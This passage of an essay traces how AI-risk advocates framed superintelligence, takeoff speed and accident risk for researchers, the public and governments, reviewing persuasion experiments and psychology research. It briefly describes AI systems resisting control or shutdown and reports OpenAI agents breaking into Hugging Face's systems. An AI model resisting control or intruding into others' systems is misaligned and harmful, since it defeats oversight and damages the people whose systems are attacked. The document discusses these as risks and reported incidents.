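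By then the intelligence explosion was easier to discuss. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so the audience advocates courted in 2016 was still the harder one to convince. A year after the interviews, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used the phrase in a title, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

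A small poll from October 2026 had similar results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online about AI that helps build better versions of itself with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought such AI already existed and only 3% thought it never would. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The question did not specify how fast the AI would improve, so someone who expects a slow takeoff could agree with all of it.

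### What researchers liked to read

A survey shows what people already think, but advocates want to know which message would change people's minds. People can enjoy a text without believing it, or believe it and do nothing. A 2023 American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which Wilson cites on a forum for effective altruists, illustrates the second case. In it, 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all.

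In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran the best-known test on machine-learning researchers. They showed 28 authors from major conferences a selection of introductions to AI safety and asked them to rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns then combined the three ratings, which mixed liking with belief. Researchers tended to prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical material, which fits the advice Steinhardt had given MIRI eight years earlier.

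The ranking weakly suggests that researchers cared more about who was writing and how than about the speed of takeoff. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays in which Steinhardt argued that larger systems can develop surprising new abilities and that future AI may differ in kind from present AI. A talk by Christiano came in the lower half and an essay by Ajeya Cotra came second to last, though both had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power came last. There were only 28 participants, and the texts differed in author, topic and length, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

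Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 and presented the main arguments about advanced AI, including the difficulty of specifying goals and the incentive an AI would have to avoid being switched off. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The gap between these figures is a reason not to treat agreement as success. Both may be too high, since people were reporting to the project that had tried to interest them, and there was no comparison group. Gates gave everyone broadly the same arguments, so the interviews can't show whether a different account of takeoff would have worked better.

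### Scott Alexander's experiment

A much larger experiment took place in September 2016, while the accident framing was still new. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers of Slate Star Codex to read an essay on AI risk and answer questions about it, to find out whether his own essay was better than the existing ones. More than 3,000 people took part. The last digit of each person's birth date determined whether they read one of four essays on AI risk or a control essay about whether people live in a simulation.

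Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned than the control group, but the essays did not differ significantly from one another in their effect. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Alexander also asked readers to rate how likely they thought each step in the argument was, on the same scale.

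| Claim | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Fast takeoff was the least believable claim, even among people who read a blog that often discussed AI risk. Alexander called it one of the weak links and pointed out that the case for worrying didn't need it. This is the clearest evidence that advocates could gain by leaving it out. But belief in it rose by 0.4 points after the reading, as much as belief in any other claim, so readers who doubted it didn't find it too outlandish to consider.

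The experiment can't show whether a mild message beats an alarming one, because all four AI essays warned about superintelligence and differed mostly in style. Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI* came closest to a respectable version, with a formal tone and a reliance on eminent names. One reader thought it would suit a good popular science magazine and that sounding mainstream was its greatest advantage. Another called it the "respectable" essay and stopped reading in the second paragraph. A third distrusted the list of important people because an outsider couldn't tell whether Cantor had picked only those who agreed with him. His essay lost more of its effect over the month than the others, which Alexander attributed to chance.

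One commenter suspected that readers had raised their scores to be polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander had tried to limit this by skipping the initial questions for half the sample, so they had no earlier score to raise, but they could still have given high scores out of politeness. About 35% of participants did not return for the follow-up. Only 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk, so his readers were a poor substitute for the officials and academics whom advocates found hardest to reach.

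### Tests on the public

Wilson's 2025 pilot study came closer to comparing gradual and sudden stories. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts. These covered expert opinion, AI that takes its goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. The gradual story raised concern the most on average, by 1.88 points, and the text on literal goals raised it the least, by 1.24. Literal goals are the main example used in the accident framing, so its advocates would hope for the opposite result.

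With 25 people per text, the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson would have needed about 210 participants for an 80% chance of detecting true differences as large as those he observed. The texts also differed in more than speed, and gradual change wasn't confined to the gradual story, since the text on expert opinion described AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". Participants reported how much their own concern had changed, and there was no control group, which probably inflates the 79% who said it had increased.

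A proper test of takeoff framing would give readers the same text with only the speed changed. One version might say that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in a week, and the other in five years. Researchers would measure whether readers liked the text, what they came to believe and whether they did anything about it. To detect a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need about 400 readers per version. None of the message tests described here worked this way, and none used officials as participants, so the evidence on government audiences comes from accounts of real meetings.

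Some other tests show how difficult persuasion is to measure. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried different arguments on about 500 Americans. They recorded how compelling people found an argument separately from how much it changed their estimate of the danger, which avoids confusing approval with belief. But they called the poll "small and scrappy" and its results very confusing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before anyone spoke, the average listener already put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power at about 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers in 2023. Speakers will learn little about sceptics from how such an audience responds to a message.

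There is better evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Kate Crawford complained in 2016. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the speed of takeoff or measure whether people acted on their concerns.

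Some people object that the risk of extinction from AI competes with other problems. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change. Advocates who avoided the word "extinction" in public may therefore have lost more support than they saved. Crawford's complaint is harder to test with a public survey, because researchers compete for grants and officials' time, and funders can't pay for work on two problems as easily as people can worry about both.

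## What happened in outreach to governments

None of the message tests included officials, but governments leave a fuller written record than academics do. They publish reports, declarations and the comments they receive, so readers can trace how the framings entered policy and check whether any view of takeoff accompanied them.

### The White House in 2016

One of the four White House symposia of 2016 was about safety and control. Carnegie Mellon University hosted it on 28 June, with a technical workshop the day before. The university's *Recorded Sessions* lists Amodei as a speaker at the workshop, less than a week after *Concrete Problems* came out. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Ed Felten of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also spoke. Advocates therefore had direct access to the office that was about to publish the government's main report on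 AI.

The office also invited written comments, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of many that dealt with safety. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics: scalable oversight and reward hacking, which were also in *Concrete Problems*, learning people's values, and making sure that an algorithm doesn't resist interruption. He said these topics held promise for "long term concerns", a mild phrase given what he had written in *Superintelligence*. This is good evidence that he fitted his words to his audience, but poor evidence that he was hiding his views, because the book was a bestseller and any official could look up what he meant.

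In the same consultation, Andrew Critch of MIRI warned more bluntly that nobody should develop superintelligent machines with the "try-it-and-see methodology" that worked for machine learning at the time.

The accident framing did provide common ground with some respondents. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but he also called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and funding for it. Alex Kozak of X, the research laboratory formerly called Google X, endorsed all five problems in *Concrete Problems*, but as a way to build "better and safer real-world products", which is much less than Amodei and his co-authors had in mind. Other respondents dismissed the larger worry. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday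 scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

The White House published its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October. It covered the problems in *Concrete Problems*, but it also openly described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines "quickly race far ahead of humans", and a dystopian version in which people lose control of their destiny or die out. The report concluded that these concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials expected human-level AI to be at least decades away, and they thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund some research on longer-term ones.

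That second reason depends on takeoff speed, though the officials didn't say so. Practising on small failures may prepare a government for bigger ones if takeoff is slow, but a fast takeoff might require quite different policies before anything alarming has happened. President Obama made a similar assumption when he told *Wired* that if general intelligence arrived over three or five decades, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". But AI could be fifty years away and still arrive with little warning.

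The government had also asked researchers how it might notice that human-level AI was getting close. Some suggested watching for single systems that could handle a growing range of tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Others expected progress to come from solving particular technical problems, above all how to transfer what a system learns in one task to another. Officials therefore heard one answer that suggests gradual progress and another that leaves room for a sudden breakthrough.

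MIRI called the White House OSTP report "very promising". Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) to a passage that compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew this was an understatement and had used it "to avoid alarming the public". He was guessing, though officials do have reputations to protect. If he was right, some of the caution in government documents came from the government rather than from the advocates who briefed it.

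### Accidents, misuse and structure

Within three years, the word "accident" had become standard in policy writing about AI. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe both worked with the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article for the national security site Lawfare, they wrote that the prevailing approach was to divide the risks into accidents and misuse, in which people use AI unethically.

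They thought this division left out too much because it concentrates on the last step before the harm. Their example was the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing the road in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that braking off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

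Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm from the situation AI creates. Suppose AI lets one country track another's missile submarines. The second country may then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so strike first in a crisis. This could start a nuclear war even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused one. Krueger later criticized talk of accidents on similar grounds, but he openly discussed human extinction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and nuclear war was the worst outcome they described.

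The fullest version of the accident framing for officials came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank started with money from Open Philanthropy. In CSET's *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) sorted failures into three kinds, which they took from DeepMind's safety researchers. In a failure of robustness, unusual conditions cause a system to malfunction. In a failure of specification, it pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people can't properly monitor or control it.

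They illustrated each kind with an invented disaster. In one, buses in several American cities carry advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and driverless taxis mistake his printed face for a pedestrian and brake suddenly, causing thousands of collisions. In another, a chip factory tells its software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines that make the chips, so there is nothing to package and the line has no outages. In a third, an American missile defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for an attack and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders retaliate.

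These examples include some ideas from the literature on superintelligence. Arnold and Toner quoted Russell's comparison of AI to a genie and wrote that a system "might even actively resist being controlled", perhaps because it had learned to do so in training. But their example of this was an aircraft autopilot with faulty wiring. A reader who knew Bostrom's work would have recognised the reference, while a congressional aide would probably have thought of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Arnold and Toner discussed a few pages later.

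Their recommendations were easy to accept. They wanted a database of accidents and near misses, more money for safety research, a national facility for testing AI systems, and cooperation with allies and possibly China. People following the theory of a weirdness budget would propose normal policies like these. The policies would also help most in a slow takeoff, because an accident database is useful only if survivable accidents occur.

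### "Safety" becomes a loaded word

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it easier to raise worries about superintelligence with governments. By the following September, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, noted that superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Carnegie's researchers disliked this because they considered claims about imminent superintelligence speculative. They also complained that Britain had built its coming summit around "safety", a word they associated with fears of superintelligence, instead of stressing democracy, privacy or jobs.

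In 2016, "safety" was a modest word that made advocates sound like ordinary engineers. By 2023, critics took it as a sign that the speaker believed in superintelligence. Evidently, a term can stop sounding respectable once enough people know who uses it.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments, including those of the United States and China, warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Officials again divided the risks into misuse and accidents, but they now accepted that either could be catastrophic, though they did not use the word "superintelligence".

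The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its January 2025 and February 2026 editions both sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They list loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliable answers. This category makes an AI takeover sound like a product fault, but the report discusses loss of control at length in a separate section.

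Politicians then began to move away from the subject. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed crime, cyberattacks and weapons. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* describes how governments at the Paris AI summit that month turned away from existential risk, a change its contributor welcomed for the time being. But the British institute kept studying loss of control and in July announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, so outsiders could infer little from its new name about what its staff feared.

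### What the documents said about speed

| Text | Name for the unintended danger | Remarks on speed |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Loss of control by super-intelligent machines | Described an intelligence explosion and put human-level AI decades away |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Accidents and structural risks | Called the pace of technological change "very hard to predict" |
| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | Failures of robustness, specification and assurance | Expected faster adoption and warned of systems that act too quickly for people to intervene |
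| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Unintended issues of control | Referred to a "rapid and uncertain rate of change" |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Treated everything from slow to extremely rapid progress as possible |
| Renaming of the UK institute, 2025 | Security risks | Made no forecast |

None of these texts predicts a slow takeoff. The oldest document describes a fast one most clearly, but does so in order to set it aside. The accident framing therefore reached governments mostly without a takeoff forecast, which counts against the idea that the framing and the gradual view spread together.

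Arnold and Toner came closest to suggesting gradual change. They compared AI to electricity: Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but it took until 1925 to electrify half of American homes. They also thought that businesses and agencies might still be using the machine learning models of 2020 decades later, just as banks and airlines still run programs in COBOL, a 1960 language. (As of 2026, models from 2020 are already obsolete, though some old software does stay in use.) Both comparisons are about how fast people adopt a technology, not how fast its abilities grow. But an official who expected AI to follow the pattern of electrification would expect to have forty-five years to adapt. A text can encourage a belief in gradual progress this way without making any claim about takeoff.

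### The quarrel over candour

As governments became more willing to listen, advocates argued about how much to tell them. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They said they kept meeting people in AI safety who privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop but asked only for smaller measures, because they thought a halt was politically impossible and feared that asking for one would make them less credible on those measures. Leahy and Alfour thought that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if everything they say is true.

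They also thought it was bad strategy. If everyone who wants a halt keeps quiet because it seems impossible, politicians will conclude that few experts want one, and it will stay impossible. This applies the Overton window argument to a particular policy. The charge of lying is harder to support. A lobbyist who asks for safety tests, and would also like a worldwide halt, hasn't deceived anyone about the tests. The accusation fits better if an official asks how bad things could get and the lobbyist gives a reassuring answer.

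MIRI made candour its official policy. Its May 2024 communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI's staff expected ordinary lawmaking to weaken any proposal through compromise. They believed politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was the death of everyone, including their own children. On this view, a softened message would fail even if it won votes, because it would leave out the reason for the law.

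In June 2025 Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, wrote "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", which urged people to say what they believed, especially if they worked in policy. He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker, so officials are more likely to treat extinction as a serious problem when an advocate plainly presents it as one than when the advocate seems embarrassed to believe in it. He added that advocates no longer had to rely on their own standing, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had said similar things. That weakens the old case for reserve, which assumed that advocates had very little credibility to draw on.

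Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to make AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known defence of quieter work. He credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' safety policies, and chip export controls. He thought public argument was a small part of the work, and that its effect would be limited while the evidence was unclear and AI had killed few people.

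Muehlhauser thought people who were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because lack of political will was the greatest obstacle. But he disagreed with the suspicion that people word things cautiously because they want to be acceptable in polite company. He said he had believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he was less sure after allowing for what other people thought. He said he and Yudkowsky spoke differently because they disagreed about how confident anyone could be. This matches what he wrote for insiders a decade earlier, when he led MIRI. It shows that a person can use moderate language for years without coming to hold a moderate view, though he is only one person and was judging his own motives.

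His list doesn't settle whether quiet work is better. Nobody knows what the same people would have achieved if they had been blunt, and he acknowledged that some of them started working on AI because of alarming books and essays. The head of CeSIA, the French safety centre, argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, that if officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient. The British institute is a partial counterexample, since it kept much of its work after losing the word "safety" from its name.

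### What advocates left out

The same essay gives some of the most direct evidence that advocates tailor what they tell governments. Its author reported that, at almost every think tank, staff who talked freely about existential risk in private were vague about it in public. CeSIA had done the same. When it redesigned its website, someone persuaded its staff to remove the page on risks to make the centre look more institutional. Its head had come to regard this as a mistake.

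In a larger case, about ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had already signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They meant it to help them gain access to officials, and they worried that officials who disagreed with one named risk would reject the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own.

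This account is nearly ideal evidence for the claim that advocates chose their framings by audience, because a participant describes the discussion and gives the reason for the omission. But it dates from about ten years after *Concrete Problems*, so it can't show why Amodei and his colleagues wrote as they did. It also concerns whether to name a risk at all, and nobody in it proposed making takeoff sound slower.

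Leahy thought even the scientists had become too cautious. When Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, Leahy complained of a "complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. The complaint is unfair to the main editions, which have sections on loss of control. But it shows that an official category such as "malfunctions" can satisfy many governments and still seem to a committed advocate to avoid the subject.

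Advocates can have reasons for reserve other than fear of ridicule. CeSIA's head conceded that organisations that look like pure advocates lose invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, said after the 2026 summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles consider talk of powerful AI impolite because they hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. An advocate who drops the term in those circles may just be avoiding an argument about American power.

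In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Such a movement would have to take up child safety, data centres and jobs to attract a crowd, and might drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that whoever organises voters will shape the result. In this dispute, the popular framing differs from the blunt one. The public may find "save our jobs" far more persuasive than warnings about extinction, so advocates who address the public instead of experts still have to decide what to leave out.

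### Reports from the meetings

Advocates often found politicians more open than expected. In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff about the risks of AI. He later wrote that many staffers were willing to discuss the risks seriously, including the most extreme ones. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, formerly of Conjecture, tested the blunt approach on a larger scale in Britain. Its staff member Leticia García Martínez reported that she had briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025, and that few of them had kept up with AI.

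ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a statement that mentioned both extinction and superintelligence and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. A ControlAI campaigner working alone in Canada then used the same method, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He got a group of MPs from several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

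These results are hard to reconcile with the belief that politicians won't listen to talk of extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that bluntness works better than an accident framing. Roughly 1,750 people sit in the British and devolved legislatures, so García Martínez had met about 4% of them, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than the rest. The campaigners also reported their own success. There was no comparison group of similar lawmakers who heard about faulty software instead, so nobody can tell how many would have signed a milder statement after a milder briefing. Signing a statement also carries little political risk for a backbencher compared with voting against the party.

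Research on persuasion gives another reason to doubt that briefings change lawmakers' minds. CeSIA's head cited a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is a very small change, and a minister's adviser has many other things to think about. If one meeting does so little, a lawmaker who signs after a single briefing was probably already sympathetic. The briefing may still have mattered by giving that person something to sign.

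CeSIA's head, whose experience was less encouraging than ControlAI's, reported that at least a third of the policymakers they had met at international forums did not know that serious people considered AI a major danger. American legislators had made more progress. Forty members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023. By one count, only about three were pushing for safety despite some harm to their political standing.

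The essay also says that the number in Congress was doubling about every five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period. If a handful means five, growth to 40 is three doublings in about 40 months, or one every 13 months or so. Doubling every five and a half months would have multiplied the number by more than 150 over that time. The faster rate might describe a recent stretch, but AI itself had improved a great deal by then, so the rate shouldn't be read as a measure of what outreach achieved.

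CeSIA's keyword counts understate how many submissions to a UN dialogue on AI raised the largest risks. Of 1,534 submissions, 518 contained the string "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". But a reader who looked for concerns about loss of control, in whatever words, found them in about 7% of the submissions, or more than 100. Only around ten of these were clearly about extinction or something similar. Most people who raised the problem used milder language, which the accident framing was meant to make possible. Nobody has checked whether the officials who read those submissions understood how serious the writers thought the problem was.

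Framing may also have mattered less than access, since careful wording can do little for advocates who don't get to meet officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior officials of the European Commission in 2023. Companies and their representatives attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12, and academics one.

### "Superintelligence" as an official word

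In September 2026 the US government adopted the term "super intelligence", which many advocates had avoided with officials. Axios reported that the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after President Trump met Xi Jinping. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Gizmodo reported on 4 October that Trump had put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

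The White House put "superintelligence" in the accord's title, but the accord has no legal force and its measures are ordinary corporate governance. In the same month, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Ten years earlier, in 2016, the White House had also described superintelligence and then recommended work on everyday risks. An official's vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to what the official will do.

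By then, the advocates' arguments had been available since at least 2014, members of Congress had heard the word in hearings in 2023, and briefings had continued for more than three years with slow results. AI had also become far more capable, most visibly at hacking. When Anthropic's model Mythos demonstrated this in the spring of 2026, it apparently got more attention from officials than years of advocacy had. CeSIA's head thought Mythos might have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. But the officials in those meetings mostly didn't consider risks beyond cyberattacks, and some asked whether it was just hype.

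In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reported in late August that around 700 agents had taken part. On 12 September Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. The White House secured its accord within three weeks.

The timing suggests that the incidents and the company heads mattered more than the briefings, since the briefings had been going on all along. It doesn't show how much was due to the incidents, to the rising capability that made them possible, or to powerful companies' wish to be seen to act. The earlier arguments may still have mattered. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes up the activist Holly Elmore's argument that an event changes minds only if people already believe that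 such an event would be a sign of danger. Officials who had never heard of loss of control might have treated the Hugging Face attack as ordinary computer crime.

Governments also continued to choose words to suit their audiences. According to the American account, both countries had agreed to the term "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China said it valued the American use of the term, then called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

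## Experiments on whether saying a thing makes the speaker believe it

Luke Muehlhauser seems to have used moderate language for years while remaining very worried about superintelligence. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether what people say usually changes what they think. Their experiments suggest that speakers' beliefs tend to shift slightly towards what they say, though how much depends on the circumstances.

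### Describing a person to suit a listener

In 1978 the psychologists E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes had people read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad. Each participant then described the man, without naming him, to a listener who supposedly knew him and had to identify him. Before describing him, participants learned that the listener either liked or disliked him.

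People who had read an essay about a man described him more kindly to listeners who liked him. When they later tried to recall the essay, their memories were skewed in the same direction as their descriptions, even when they were first asked to recall it two weeks later. Their opinion of the man shifted too. Higgins and Rholes called this effect "saying is believing". It disappeared when participants knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a description but never wrote one, so knowing the listener's attitude was not enough to produce it.

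Higgins first gave a cognitive explanation, in which people's own slanted words shape what they later remember. In 1992 he proposed a social explanation, in which speakers come to trust their slanted description because they feel they share it with someone else (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021). He called this a shared reality.

Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested this by telling some people, after they had written their descriptions, that the listener had identified the man, and telling others that the listener had failed. Only the first group's memories were biased. In another experiment, people adjusted their descriptions for a listener from a different social group, but their memories didn't change to match. The difference depended on how much they trusted the listener's judgment of other people.

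Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017), in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, again found a weaker bias when the listener was an outsider. Pinelli et al. (2022) call shared reality the necessary condition for the effect, but note that experimenters don't usually measure it directly.

The basic effect has replicated several times. Echterhoff and colleagues cite five follow-up papers from 1982 to 2002, three of them by Higgins and his collaborators, and *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports replicating it with the classic procedure. None of these was a joint test by dozens of laboratories. When psychologists tested a more famous effect on that scale, the result was much less favorable.

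### Arguing against one's own view

That effect comes from induced-compliance experiments, in which experimenters get people to say or write something they disagree with. In the best-known early one, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's 1959 study, people did a very boring task and then told someone else that it was enjoyable. Some were paid $1 for this and others $20. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than a comparison group did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher than that group.

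Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Someone who lies for $20 has an obvious reason for lying, but someone who lies for $1 doesn't, and can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the task was quite interesting after all.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money, reminding some participants that they were free to refuse and telling others to go ahead. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, people who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote essays in favour of it, and those who had a choice changed their minds far more. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, at least five times the typical effect in social psychology, but each group had only ten people.

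If choice matters this much, a researcher who freely decides to soften a claim should come to believe the softer version, while an employee who softens it to follow a communications policy should be fairly unlikely to.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the claim about choice with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In nearly every laboratory, students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. A comparison group suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion at least a week earlier, which let the researchers measure how it changed.

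| What students wrote | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in favour, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments in favour, on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions about other policies | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The effect of choice failed to replicate. Students who got the reminder felt freer to refuse, by about two points on a nine-point scale, but they changed their minds no more than the others. The effect of writing the arguments did replicate. Students who argued for higher fees moved about half a point (roughly 0.3 standard deviations) further than those who wrote about something else, though they still strongly opposed the increase.

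Dissonance theory also doesn't easily explain the result that held up. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the comparison group, as the theory predicts. But among those who had a choice, the most uncomfortable students supported the policy least. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they hadn't designed the study to examine feelings. They think the students may simply have persuaded themselves by coming up with reasons.

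Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones blamed the study's design, because even the low-choice group, who received instructions, felt moderately free and so may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that the low-choice group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had counted as support for the theory. They agreed that one failed replication doesn't refute cognitive dissonance theory, since there are other ways to test it.

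But they also listed about 100 earlier induced-compliance experiments. None was preregistered, and only three averaged more than 50 people per group. The older evidence about choice is therefore weak, and there is little reason to expect an advocate who volunteers to soften a message to be affected more than one whose employer requires it.

### The debating tournaments

Competitive debaters are more like professional advocates than students writing for five minutes in a cubicle are, because debaters are practised at persuasion and care about doing it well. Tournament organisers also assign them a side at random, so any later difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment.

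Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before they spoke. They estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. They also estimated the chance that their side would win in most of the other rooms, so that confidence in their own speaking would not affect the answer. Accurate answers improved their odds of winning a cash prize. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion.

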